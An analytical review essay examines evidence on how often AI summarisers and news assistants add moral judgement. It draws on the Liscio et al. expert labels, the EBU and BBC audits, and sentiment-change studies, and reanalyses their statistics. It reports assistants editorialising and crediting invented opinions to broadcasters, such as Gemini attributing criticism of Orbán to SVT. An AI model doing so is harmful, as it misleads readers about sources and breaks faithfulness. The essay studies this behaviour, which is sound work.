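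Direct has the lowest QAFactEval and SummaC scores of the four prompts, and it also scores lowest with Command R+ and DeepSeek R1. Added moral wording could be part of the reason. But CoT, which drew the most complaints from the experts about additions, scored almost as well as Plain on QAFactEval, so using that score to screen for moral additions would not have ruled CoT out.

### Ratings from 62 crowd workers

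The crowd workers, all living in the United States, read an article and highlighted every passage that seemed morally framed to them. They then used a slider to rate how well each of the five summaries preserved each passage, from 1 (not present) to 5 (clearly present). The final data include two sets of ratings for each of the 60 articles, from 62 workers. The researchers excluded another 15 people who failed simple attention checks.

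This procedure cannot detect moral judgement that a summary adds, because the sliders are attached to passages of the article. A worker who read the short Mill Street report would probably have nothing to highlight, so a summary saying that the council "abandons" homeless people would get no rating.

The procedure works reasonably well for moral loss. On a five-point scale, Class averaged 3.40, Oracle 3.33, Direct 3.22, CoT 3.20 and Plain 3.15. Class and Oracle each scored significantly higher than the other three prompts, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.037, but the best prompt beat the worst by only a quarter of a point. Five prompts allow ten pairwise comparisons, so if the published p-values are uncorrected, a strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and none of the differences in the crowd's ratings would be significant.

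The ratings support the idea behind the word lists. Stretches that kept at least one labelled word in the summary had average ratings between 3.54 and 3.76, depending on the prompt, above the overall averages. Class summaries had 24% more such stretches than Plain summaries, and Oracle summaries had 39% more. But keeping more words did not always help. Among workers who had highlighted only one to three stretches, Oracle ranked last of the five prompts. The researchers suspect that including a long list of words leaves less room for the article's main points.

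No automatic score predicted the crowd's ratings. For each prompt, the researchers correlated each article's average rating with the five automatic scores and with the length of the summary. The 30 correlations range from −0.22 to 0.28, and the researchers report none as significant. Three exceed 0.25, about the level a single correlation over 60 articles would need to be significant, but chance alone would produce one or two such correlations in 30.

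Liscio and colleagues conclude that only people can judge whether moral framing has survived. They may be right, but the ratings are noisy. Only two workers rated each article, each rated the stretches of text they had picked themselves, and workers who highlighted more gave lower scores. This noise pulls any correlation with the ratings towards zero. The two prompts that kept the most labelled words, Oracle and Class, also had the two highest average ratings from the crowd. Counting labelled words may therefore help compare prompts, even if it cannot distinguish well-summarised articles from badly summarised ones.

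### Eight experts and their reasons

The experts were four doctoral students, three postdoctoral researchers and an assistant professor, all based in Europe and aged between 26 and 35. They studied media from the perspective of political communication, behavioural science or philosophy, and the authors recruited them through their own network. The experts scored the five Llama-3-70B summaries of each of 24 articles. They did not score summaries from the other two models, so the study's findings about additions apply only to Llama-3-70B.

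The experts' average scores were 2.83 for Plain, 3.46 for Direct, 3.67 for CoT, 3.71 for Oracle and 3.96 for Class. Plain scored significantly lower than each of the others (p-values between 0.002 and 0.016). The four preservation prompts did not differ significantly from one another, which the researchers attributed to the small number of articles.

They therefore turned to the reasons the experts had written for their different scores. For each reason, the researchers labelled both summaries in the pair. If an expert wrote that Class had kept a politician's morally loaded quotation and Plain had dropped it, Class got the label "quote preservation" and Plain got "quote omission". Another label was for moral addition.

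The paper gives these labels only as percentages, so I inferred the counts in the next table by finding the smallest whole numbers that reproduce them. For Plain, 1, 2 and 22 labels out of 38 give the published 2.6%, 5.3% and 57.9%. The inference is fairly safe, although the published percentages for Direct and CoT each add up to only 98%, as if one label were missing from each. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for small counts, and are calculated as if the labels were independent.

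| Prompt | Labels (inferred) | Moral addition | 95% interval for addition | Moral modification | Moral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38 | 1 (2.6%) | 0.5–13.5% | 2 (5.3%) | 22 (57.9%) |
| Direct | 49 | 7 (14.3%) | 7–27% | 3 (6.1%) | 17 (34.7%) |
| CoT | 47 | 11 (23.4%) | 14–37% | 1 (2.1%) | 10 (21.3%) |
| Oracle | 36 | 6 (16.7%) | 8–32% | 0 | 15 (41.7%) |
| Class | 41 | 1 (2.4%) | 0.4–13% | 0 | 1 (2.4%) |

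The 23.4% for CoT is a share of about 47 labels, not of summaries or neutral passages. The same addition can also be counted up to four times, because each of an article's five summaries is compared with the other four. If a CoT summary called a decision shameful when the article did not, an expert could mention it in the comparisons with Plain, Direct, Oracle and Class. If one expert handled each article and each comparison produced one label per summary, the 11 CoT labels could come from three to 11 of the 24 CoT summaries. The same reasoning gives two to seven summaries for Direct, two to six for Oracle, and one each for Plain and Class. These figures include only summaries in which an expert chose to mention an addition.

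Repetition also makes the intervals too narrow. If all comments on a given summary repeated one another, the 47 CoT labels would carry no more information than 24 independent ones, and the CoT interval would widen to about 11% to 43%. Even if all the comments were independent, some of the gaps would be weak evidence of a real difference. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between Plain and CoT about once in 100 tries, between Plain and Oracle about once in 20, and between Plain and Direct about once in eight. Only the gap between Plain and CoT stands out clearly, and repeated comments weaken the evidence for it too.

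### Are the experts' examples moral?

The paper quotes two comments that received the addition label. One is the objection to "a blow for the Trump campaign", a phrase that editorialises but, as the previous section explained, is only arguably moral. In the other, an expert complains that an "extra layer" changes the overall meaning of "the revelations". The expert does not name the added words, so readers cannot tell whether they were moral. The two comments may well describe the same summary, in which case they also illustrate the repeated counting.

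A third comment looks more like a moral addition than either of these, but the researchers labelled it modification. The expert complained that a summary had "added too much moral-related phrasing", and gave two examples. The first, "Fair and respectful media representation of women in politics", is plainly moral because it sets a standard of fairness and implies that someone fell short of it. The second, "Conservative critics like Brent Bozell", describes the politics of an American media critic. A reader might take "conservative" as a compliment or an insult, but the phrase contains no moral judgement.

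A summary that replaces one moral framing with another also adds moral wording, so the distinction between the addition and modification labels is slight. The paper combines them when it reports that they appear in over 20% of the evaluations of Direct and CoT. Together they account for 20.4% of the labels for Direct, 25.5% for CoT, 16.7% for Oracle, 7.9% for Plain and 2.4% for Class. Direct's combined share is less than three times Plain's, while its share for addition alone, 14.3%, is more than five times Plain's.

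Some labels for moral loss were also applied loosely. One expert said that a summary "loses the speculative tone of the text and presents everything as factual". That is a serious fault in a news summary, but it concerns certainty rather than moral wording. The few published examples cannot show how often this happened. Still, neither of the two published examples of addition is as clear as "abandon" in place of "close", and it would be unwise to assume that all 26 addition labels mark cases that clear. If half of the CoT labels were for other kinds of editorialising, the share for moral wording would fall to about 12%.

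### Did the models lack "proper guidance"?

Liscio and colleagues take the additions as a sign that "without proper guidance" summarisers may project their own moral biases onto neutral passages. This explanation fits Direct and CoT, whose prompts ask for moral framing but give no reliable information about where the article contains any. It does not fit Plain, whose prompt contains no moral guidance. Of the 38 labels drawn from the experts' reasons for Plain, 22 were for moral loss and only one was for addition. Without moral guidance, Llama-3-70B apparently toned down the journalist's moral language much more often than it added moral judgement.

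A simpler explanation is that a summariser adds moral wording when someone asks it for moral wording. Direct provides some evidence for this. With that prompt, Llama kept on average 6.20 of the journalist's labelled words, less than half a word more than with Plain. Yet the experts scored the Direct summaries 0.63 points higher. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the labelled words. Some of it was probably honest paraphrase or fuller quotation, but the seven addition labels suggest that the model also supplied moral wording of its own. (The word counts cover all 400 articles and the experts read summaries of only 24, so the comparison is rough.)

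The role given to the model may also have contributed. All four preservation prompts told the model that it was "a moral expert", and Plain did not. Plain and Direct therefore differ in role as well as in the request itself, and the study has no prompt that combines the moral role with an ordinary request for a summary. However, Class used the same role and received one addition label, so if that result is reliable, the role alone is not enough to cause frequent additions.

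Oracle and Class make the cleanest comparison in the study because their prompts are identical apart from the list of words. Oracle received six addition labels and Class one, even though Oracle's list came from human annotators and the classifier behind Class made many mistakes. If good guidance prevented additions, Oracle should have received no more of these labels than Class.

One possible reason is the length of Oracle's list. A median of 21.5 words is a lot to fit into a summary of at most 200, and a model given a word without its sentence can easily attach it to the wrong person or act. This can be seen in the distorted quotation from the Kyodo News article, described in the previous section. It comes from a CoT summary, for which the model had first listed "regrettable" and "negative" as single moral words. But CoT's lists were the shortest of the three and its summaries received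 the most addition labels, so list length can be only part of the explanation. Summary length does not help explain the additions either, since CoT summaries averaged 152 words on the test articles and Class summaries 174.

The difference between Oracle and Class could also be due to chance. If the labels were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 20 tries, but the labels are not independent.

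The way the researchers collected the reasons raises a further doubt, because it could produce low figures for both Plain and Class even if all five prompts led to the same number of additions. Plain had the lowest scores, and an expert who has just written that a summary dropped the article's central condemnation may not also mention a loaded verb. Class had the highest scores, so its summary was usually the better one in a pair, and experts explained what was good about it. Of its 41 labels, 35 are positive. Direct, CoT and Oracle scored in between, where a smaller fault such as an addition was more likely to decide a comparison. The published figures cannot separate this effect from a real difference between the prompts.

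### A test with editing instead of summarising

Independent evidence makes it more likely that the difference between Plain and the less successful preservation prompts is real. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) gave 12 small open models about 21,000 short texts from tweets, Reddit posts and news, including sentences from EMONA. Human annotators had marked half of the texts as moral and half as non-moral. The models had to revise, rewrite or continue each text. A separate program scored each original text and the model's output from 0 to 1 on each of the five moral foundations.

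Greco and colleagues summarise the result as an average change in the five scores, giving extra weight to changes around the midpoint of 0.5. Zero means no change, and the measure can theoretically range from −1.5 to 1.5. When the prompt asked only for a revision or a rewrite, the average change was between −0.03 and 0.05 for every model. Non-moral texts stayed non-moral at both low and high randomness.

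A second prompt asked the models to emphasise any moral dimension they detected, and to return the text unchanged if they detected none. The average change for rewriting rose from 0.015 to 0.520 with Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and slightly later relative of the Llama model in the summary study. The increase was similar for most other models but much smaller for the Qwen models. Despite the instruction, the models also added moral expressions "extensively" to texts that had looked morally neutral. News was more affected than social media. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o behaved much like the small models.

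Greco and colleagues used a fixed scoring program, so the explanation based on experts' comparisons does not apply to their result. The program's errors cannot easily explain it either, since the same program measured almost no change after the ordinary requests. But the experiment differs from summarising in two important ways: "emphasise" is a stronger instruction than "preserve", and an editor of a short text does not have to decide what to leave out.

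Continuing a text had a different effect. Even when the prompt did not mention morality, the average change was between 0.22 and 0.45, and the models added moral content, mostly about authority and loyalty, to non-moral texts. A continuation has to add something that the original text did not contain, and the closing sentence of a summary sometimes does the same. A plain prompt may therefore be less safe for closing sentences than for the rest of a summary, although neither study tested this.

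Both studies suggest that the main risk is asking for moral content, and neither supports the idea that a summariser moralises mostly because nobody has told it how to treat morality. How much a word list helps is much less certain. The only evidence that it helps is one addition label for Class, and Oracle's six labels are evidence against it.

### Replications and newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the expert evaluation, with either the original models or newer ones. The closest work is *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), which measured framing of any kind, moral or not, in summaries by 27 older systems. The addition labels therefore still describe only one model from April 2024, summarising mostly American news in English. It is unclear from these figures whether newer models would follow an instruction to preserve an author's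 framing more exactly, or overdo it and add more moral judgement.

A repeat would not be difficult to set up. In July 2025, Liscio and colleagues released the code for generating the summaries, which needs only a different model to produce new ones. They published the instructions for the crowd workers and the experts on the same day, and they state that the supplemental material includes the summaries themselves. There should be about 24,000 summaries, not counting Class, from 400 articles, four prompts, three models and five seeds. Experts read fewer than a hundred of them for those four prompts, all by Llama-3-70B, so most of the summaries from these older models are still unread.

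Researchers who repeat the study could settle the question about the role by adding two prompts. One would give the "moral expert" role with an ordinary request for a summary, and the other would give the Direct instruction without the role. They would also have to label every summary by checking it against its article, as in the five steps of the previous section, instead of using experts' reasons for preferring one summary to another.

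The 60 test articles would be too few for this. If each summary covers about three neutral passages, 60 articles would provide about 180 passages per prompt, and the margin of error on an addition rate of 3% would be about 2.5 percentage points. All 400 articles would provide about 1,200 passages and reduce the margin to about one point, or slightly more after accounting for similarity between passages from the same article.

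## Other counts: audits of AI assistants and studies of slanted summaries

The study by Liscio and colleagues labelled additions in one model's summaries of 24 articles. Other researchers have collected far more material but counted different things. Broadcasters counted opinions that AI assistants added to answers about the news, and computer scientists counted summaries that were more positive or more negative than the original text. Both counts include an unknown proportion of moral additions.

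### How 22 broadcasters tested four assistants

The largest set of human ratings comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Twenty-two organisations from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. Most were European, but Canadian public radio and television and the American network NPR also joined.

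The tests covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with default settings, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four can search the web, and they usually answer questions about the news by combining material from several pages and linking to some of them.

Every organisation put the same 30 questions to each assistant, starting a new chat each time. The organisers chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Testers began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their own organisation's material, for example "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the questions in Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets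 of answers.

Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation and context, choosing "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know" for each criterion. After refusals, technical failures and absences, the organisers had ratings for 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

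Editorialisation, the broadcasters' term for an added point of view or value judgement, is broader than moral addition, because many points of view have nothing to do with morality. The journalists were asked whether an answer that used their organisation's content introduced editorialisation "or opinions attributed to your organization", so they could also have marked an answer that presented someone else's opinion as the broadcaster's.

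### One answer in 16, or one in five

The question applied only to the 2,221 answers that used the organisation's content or claimed to. The journalists found significant editorialisation in 141 of these, or 6%, and gave another 305 the milder rating of "some issues". The table is calculated from the counts in the audit's appendix.

| Assistant | Answers | Significant issues | Some issues | Either |
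|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 469 | 17 (3.6%) | 64 (13.6%) | 81 (17.3%) |
| Copilot | 564 | 19 (3.4%) | 57 (10.1%) | 76 (13.5%) |
| Gemini | 568 | 64 (11.3%) | 100 (17.6%) | 164 (28.9%) |
| Perplexity | 620 | 41 (6.6%) | 84 (13.5%) | 125 (20.2%) |
| All four | 2,221 | 141 (6.3%) | 305 (13.7%) | 446 (20.1%) |

The 2,221 answers include 117 without a usable rating. The journalists chose "don't know" for 73 of them, and decided that the other 44 did not cite their organisation's content after all. Leaving these out raises the overall rates slightly, to 6.7% and 21.2%.

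Whether one counts the milder cases matters much more. The EBU considered editorialisation significant if it could undermine a broadcaster's impartiality and erode trust, which is a measure of potential damage. The 20% figure is more relevant to how often assistants add judgement at all, because small moral judgements count too. It is also less reliable. Project teams at each organisation rechecked every issue that a journalist had rated significant, to see whether the evidence was clear and the category correct, but the audit describes no such check for the milder ratings. Readers often disagree about borderline wording, and each journalist rated only about 11 answers on average, so a second group of journalists might well have produced quite a different number of "some issues" ratings.

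The checks that the EBU describes would remove false alarms from the 141 significant cases, but they would not find cases that a journalist had missed. However, the journalists may have been too strict, because they were judging how a machine had treated their own employer's work, and the EBU was using the results to press AI companies and regulators for changes. Hiding the assistants' names makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but it does not correct for strictness towards all of them.

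Gemini's rate is higher than Copilot's or ChatGPT's. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval is about 9% to 14% for Gemini, 2% to 5% for Copilot and 2% to 6% for ChatGPT. The answers all come from the same 30 questions, so they aren't independent, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that Gemini wrote more opinionated prose, because its higher rate of editorialisation is probably due in part to faulty sourcing. In 54% of its answers, the journalists found phrases such as "according to Radio France" with no link, or with a link to another outlet. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. When Gemini credits an answer to Radio France, any opinion in it appears to be Radio France's, which gives the journalist a reason to report editorialisation. The same opinion might not count in an answer that credits nobody.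 The journalists also assessed how well every answer separated opinion from fact, whatever its sources, and Gemini did about as well as the others. They found significant problems in 6.1% of its answers, against 5.9% for Copilot, 6.5% for Perplexity and 7.5% for ChatGPT.

The EBU suspects that some of these false credits arose because the prompt asked for a particular broadcaster's material, and Gemini credited the broadcaster without finding its articles. If so, the test prompt raised the count. Something similar may have happened in the study by Liscio and colleagues, where asking the model to preserve moral framing seems to have led it to add some of its own.

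The share of answers with significant editorialisation also varied between the broadcasters, from 2% to 15%. Much of this spread could be chance, because an average set contained only about 97 relevant answers. If the true rate were 6.3% everywhere, 23 sets of that size would typically range from about 2% to 11% or 12%. Chance could therefore explain the lowest figure, and the highest is only weak evidence that assistants editorialise more in some languages or about some broadcasters. The EBU advises caution with such comparisons and adds that the organisations may not have applied the scale in quite the same way.

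### Which of the added opinions were moral?

The EBU published examples from five broadcasters but did not divide the 141 cases by type. The last column of the table is based on the distinction between moral and other evaluations in the earlier section on checking summaries.

| Wording in the answer | Assistant and broadcaster | What it judges | Moral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump used "simplistic, even flawed, methods" to set tariffs | ChatGPT, RTBF (Belgium) | Competence | No |
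| "positive steps in the fight against climate change" | ChatGPT, NOS/NPO (Netherlands) | Whether a change is welcome | Probably not |
| Trump used "his own, politically motivated formula" | Perplexity, ZDF (Germany) | Motive | Arguable |
| "exaggerated figures" justified the tariffs | ChatGPT, Radio France | Accuracy, perhaps honesty | Arguable |
| "it is crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures" | Gemini, ARD (Germany) | What people should do | Arguable |

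The phrase "simplistic, even flawed" is plainly editorialisation. ChatGPT credited the claim to RTBF, but RTBF's journalist noted that the broadcaster had used neither word. The phrase is not a moral judgement, though, because it only means that the president's staff calculated badly.

"Politically motivated" is harder to classify. Most readers would probably take it as a criticism, because it implies that the president began with the political result and worked backwards, but it could also be read as a description, since tariffs are political decisions. The two ZDF pages that Perplexity cited did not describe the formula this way. "Exaggerated" is also ambiguous, since people can exaggerate by mistake or to deceive.

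In the ARD example, Gemini included a recommendation among factual claims. It also wrote that a "drastic and rapid reduction" of emissions to zero was necessary to slow climate change. That sentence only states what the goal requires, so someone who did not care about slowing climate change could still accept it. "It is crucial to limit the rise" endorses the goal. Many scientists and most governments endorse it too, but Gemini attributed the endorsement to ARD's news programme *Tagesschau* without linking to any report in which the programme had said so.

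NOS/NPO objected to "positive" because some people consider climate measures inadequate or harmful when others call them progress. ChatGPT cited no source for that phrase, but the sources it cited elsewhere were from NOS, so a reader could easily assume that this was the broadcaster's view. The Radio France example has the same problem, since it comes from an uncited closing sentence that summed up the tariffs as "a protectionist approach" that had met with "fierce criticism".

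None of the five is as clear a moral addition as "abandon" for "close", and three are arguable. The EBU chose the examples to illustrate a range of problems, so they don't show what share of all 141 cases were moral. If a quarter of the significant cases were, the rate of added moral judgement would be 1.6% of answers, and if half were, it would be 3.2%.

### Moral wording under another heading

The harshest moral term in the audit's examples appears outside the chapter on editorialisation. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini answered in part that Hungary had passed a "slave law" allowing employers to demand up to 400 hours of overtime a year. Gemini put the term in quotation marks but did not say whose it was. It cited an SVT article about protests against the law. The audit treats this as a failure to separate opinion from fact.

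In a summary, it would be a borderline case of moral addition. The word is in the source, but the judgement is no longer attributed to the people who made it, much as the summary of the Mill Street report used "cruel" without attributing it to Ruth Adler. The quotation marks help a little because they show that the term is somebody's. Copilot made the same error without quotation marks, though about a less moral matter, when it told the Czech broadcaster ČRo as a fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history". This was a politician's opinion, given in an interview.

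Gemini also wrote that "critics, including SVT" believed that Orbán had undermined democratic institutions. This attributes the judgement to the wrong source, because SVT had reported the criticism but, according to the broadcaster, never made it. Although the criticism exists, the summary badly misleads readers about SVT's role in it.

The broadcasters' figure for editorialisation therefore leaves out some of the errors that count as moral additions. The journalists also found significant problems with opinion and fact in 176 of the 2,709 answers, and 107 of these problems involved the organisation's own content. Some answers probably had both faults, but the published totals do not show how many. Between 141 and 248 of the 2,221 answers (6% to 11%) had at least one of the two, depending on how many of the 107 also contained significant editorialisation. This range still covers every kind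 of opinion.

### "Restrained" Iran and "aggressive" Israel

An earlier audit, which the BBC carried out alone and published in February 2025, includes a clearer example of added moral judgement. The BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news, and its journalists rated 362 answers. Price (2025), in *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news*, describes an answer in which Perplexity called Iran's actions in the Middle East conflict "restrained" and Israel's response "aggressive". The BBC article it used did not describe them that way.

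Both words judge as well as describe. Calling a government "restrained" implies that it could have done more damage and gives it credit for holding back. "Aggressive" can be neutral, as in "aggressive treatment" in medicine, but next to "restrained" it almost certainly implies blame. Together, the words imply that the restrained side behaved better. People would disagree about that, and the BBC's reporters had left the judgement to their audience.

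The example would count as a moral addition if it came from a summary, but Perplexity was answering a question rather than summarising one article. It is also only one example, and Price does not give a rate for editorialisation in that audit. The headline figure of 51% is the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind.

For the BBC's own answers, that figure fell to 37% in the second audit. Part of the improvement may come from the questions, which the organisers had to settle further in advance than in the first audit. As a result, fewer questions were about stories that were still developing when the assistants answered, and assistants are known to struggle with those. The fall in the total also does not show whether the assistants had become less opinionated.

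There does not seem to have been a third round by December 2026, although the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis when the second came out. When it called for stricter accountability for AI companies at an event in Geneva in July 2026, it still relied on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The time the work takes may be one reason for the apparent lack of a new round, as journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Meanwhile, the assistants change quickly. ChatGPT's default model had already moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5 before the audit was published.

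### Why an answer is not a summary

Even if every added opinion were moral, the audits' rates would not carry over to summaries, partly because some of the audit questions call for a verdict. "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" has no direct answer that avoids judging him, and "Is climate change getting better?" prompts the assistant to say what would be better. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 40% of the answers about Orbán and 38% of the answers about climate change, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

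Some questions that didn't invite judgement were also difficult. The one about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake produced significant issues in 47% of answers, no doubt mostly because the number kept changing. A person who pastes in the Mill Street report and asks for a summary has not asked whether the council was right, which is a reason to expect fewer opinions in summaries than in answers to a question about a politician's character. However, several of the 30 questions, such as the one about the Pope, left very little room for moralising, and a summary of a heated political story leaves much more.

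The assistants also combined several sources. Suppose an answer about tariffs cites ZDF for a sentence containing "politically motivated", but the phrase came from a newspaper column the assistant had also found. The assistant would have attributed a columnist's judgement to a broadcaster rather than invented one. The reader is misled either way, but the remedy in this case would be better attribution, not a less opinionated model. SVT's journalist complained of such a "mishmash" of opinions, facts and analysis from different sources. When a summariser is given only one article, the wording it adds cannot have come from another article it was given.

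Finally, the audits' rates are per answer, and each answer gives an assistant several chances to add an opinion. If a typical answer had ten sentences, each equally and independently likely to contain an added opinion, a rate of 6.3% of answers would correspond to about 0.65% of sentences, and a rate of 20% to about 2.2%. The real number of chances per answer is unknown and must have differed a good deal between assistants. Copilot had the lowest rate of editorialisation, possibly only because it wrote the shortest answers.

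### Summaries that change the sentiment

Sentiment is easier to measure than editorialisation because a program can classify a text as positive, negative or neutral without anyone reading it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) compared the sentiment of texts with that of summaries written by language models. On average across the models, the summary changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases, which the researchers call framing bias.

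The texts included Amazon product reviews and interviews from news broadcasts. The researchers tested five open models with about 3 billion to 27 billion parameters, and the older commercial model GPT-3.5-turbo, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Llama-3-8B, a small model related to the one Liscio and colleagues studied, changed the sentiment of 14.5% of the reviews but 21.9% of the interviews.

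A summary can change the sentiment of a text without adding a loaded word, so the 26% is not the rate at which summarisers add a slant. In one of the study's examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The review was classified as neutral and the summary as negative, although the summary contains only the customer's own points. It keeps the complaints but leaves out most of the praise, including the remark that the tablet is "fun" and "useful" for the price. This change of emphasis is arguably fair, since the customer decided to return the tablet.

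The measure also counts changes in both directions, so toning down a furious text to neutral counts as much as making a neutral text furious. For the longer Mill Street report, leaving out Adler's "cruel betrayal" could register as a change, although the error is moral loss. The measure could also miss a real moral addition. A program may well classify the news that a shelter is closing for lack of money as negative already. If the summary then says that the council voted to "abandon" homeless people, it is negative too, and the program records no change.

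Classification errors also inflate such a figure. If a program labeled 90% of texts correctly and its errors on an article and its summary were independent, the two labels would differ in about 18% of pairs even if no summary had altered anything. In practice the inflation should be smaller, because a program that mislabels an article will often mislabel its summary in the same way. Still, some of the 26% is likely to be noise, and separating that noise from real changes would require classifying faithful human summaries in the same way for comparison.

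The same researchers tested whether the changes affect people. They picked reviews and summaries with extreme differences, for example a negative review with a positive summary, and recruited 70 people to read one or the other for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the original reviews. The researchers describe this as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%.

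The researchers selected the most extreme cases, so the experiment shows the effect a large change of framing can have rather than the effect of an average summary. It also concerns shopping, and readers who want to know whether a radio is any good have reason to rely on a summary's overall impression. They may be harder to sway about a war or a politician on whom they already have an opinion.

Sentiment changed in 26% of the summaries, whereas in the experiment by Greco and colleagues, ordinary requests to revise or rewrite short texts left their moral content almost unchanged. The difference may arise because the two studies used different measures and only the summarisers had to leave things out. If omission causes many of the changes in sentiment, the 26% figure is mainly evidence about what summarisers drop, rather than about the words they add.

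### Why nobody should average these figures

Averaging the 6% and 26% figures would not give a meaningful rate, because they measure different things. The 6% is a share of answers to questions, as judged by journalists who looked for opinions. The 26% is the share of summaries in which a sentiment label changed. The figures from Liscio and colleagues are shares of the labels for experts' comments. Weighting the studies by size would make the average more misleading, since the largest studies measure things furthest from added moral judgement.

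Two of the figures come closest to measuring how often AI news summaries add moral judgement. The broadcasters' figure for editorialisation, 20%, has the better denominator and a nearly suitable definition, and people compared the wording with the cited source. But it covers opinions of all kinds, in answers rather than summaries. The expert labels concern summaries of single news articles, and the researchers tried to separate moral additions from other faults, but the labels give no rate per summary. The 20% can serve as a rough ceiling for how often those assistants, in mid-2025, added a moral judgement that a journalist would notice as editorialisation and that appeared to come from the broadcaster. The ceiling does not cover quoted judgements that the assistants repeated without attribution, which the journalists may have recorded in the category for opinion and fact. It also does not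 apply to a model told to preserve or emphasise moral framing.

The table sets out what each source counted.

| Source | Texts and systems | What was counted | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liscio and colleagues | News summaries by Llama-3-70B, five prompts | Labels for moral addition | All labels from the experts' reasons, for each prompt | 2.4% to 23.4% |
| EBU, editorialisation | Answers about the news from four free assistants | Added opinions and value judgements of any kind | 2,221 answers that used the broadcaster's content | 6% significant, 20% including milder cases |
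| EBU, opinion and fact | The same assistants and questions | Opinions presented as facts or credited to the wrong source | 2,709 answers | 6% significant, 24% including milder cases |
| BBC audit, as described by Price | Answers about the news from the same four assistants | Significant issues of any kind | 362 answers | 51% |
| Alessa and colleagues | Summaries by small or older models, including summaries of product reviews and interviews | Changes between positive, negative and neutral sentiment | Summaries, averaged across models | 26.42% |
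| Greco and colleagues | Revisions and rewrites of short texts by 12 small open models | Average change in moral content | Not a share (scale from −1.5 to 1.5) | −0.03 to 0.05 after ordinary requests |

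## Why a summariser adds moral wording

A summariser's choice of words depends on the instruction, the article and the model's training, and moral wording could come from any of these or from a combination. For example, an instruction might lead a model to moralise about a shelter closure, while the model's training makes "abandon" the word it is most likely to use. Few of the relevant experiments used summaries, so most of the evidence is indirect.

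### An instruction that mentions morality

The prompt is the best-supported cause, because both the summary study and the editing experiment by Greco and colleagues point to it.

Even a mild instruction may lead a summariser to add moral wording. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers asked models to make their output more moral or less moral, in strong and in weak wording. Every model's output changed in the requested direction, and the weak request for more morality worked almost as well as the strong one. This could explain why a summariser asked only to "preserve" moral framing still adds some. However, the researchers scored how moral the text was, and a model could presumably raise that score by describing kinder behaviour, without praising or condemning anyone.

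The prompt can't explain all of the added moral wording. The nearly identical Class and Oracle prompts produced different numbers of addition labels, and the broadcasters' journalists found added opinions even though nobody had asked the assistants for moral framing.

### Shortening the text

A judging word is often shorter than the description it replaces. "The council voted to close the shelter without arranging beds elsewhere for the people who sleep there" is 17 words long, while "the council abandoned homeless residents" is five. If summarisers often save space this way, a tighter word limit should produce more added judgement. Liscio and colleagues set the same 200-word limit for every prompt, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

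Experiments in which models repeatedly retell a text show the effects of much heavier compression. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers passed texts along chains of models and measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. How these changed depended on the starting text, the instruction and the model. The researchers did not measure moral wording.

A newer experiment comes closer. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and asked it to pass on the important parts. They then gave each output to a fresh copy of the model with the same request, for 100 steps. One text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. After 100 steps it had shrunk to about 50 words and kept about nine of the 26 details that the researchers tracked. They describe the change as deletion, because the model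 dropped details without replacing them with generic content. This counts against the idea that compression usually turns descriptions into labels, but the researchers were not looking for judging words, and there is little to blame anyone for in a library renovation.

Judgement may also enter when retelling removes quotations and hedges. In the same chains, these were among the first things lost, half of them within one to three retellings, while the factual claims that the hedges qualified often survived. The "cruel decision" summary of the shelter vote could arise this way.

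### Moral words that spread through an article

A summariser can also move a word from one subject to another, as happened with "negative" in the summary of the Kyodo News article. The number of quotations suggests this may not be unusual. The 60 test articles averaged 4.27 quoted passages. The CoT summaries averaged 3.98, though they were only about 150 words long, and the Plain summaries averaged 1.15. Liscio and colleagues note that some quotations in the summaries don't match any in the article, so part of the CoT total may be single words cut out of their sentences. But the Class summaries averaged 3.37 quotations, and the experts hardly ever complained of additions in those.

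An article's tone may also affect how a summariser describes a single act within it. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) took descriptions of everyday acts and gave the narrator a good or bad mood unrelated to the act. Good moods raised the models' ratings of how acceptable the act was by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and bad moods lowered them by up to 1.15. Smaller models' ratings shifted more. A summariser might therefore treat a neutrally reported act more harshly when the rest of the article is angry, but the study measured ratings, not the wording of summaries. A direct test would add an unrelated scandal to the end of the Mill Street report and check whether summaries changed "close" to "abandon" more often.

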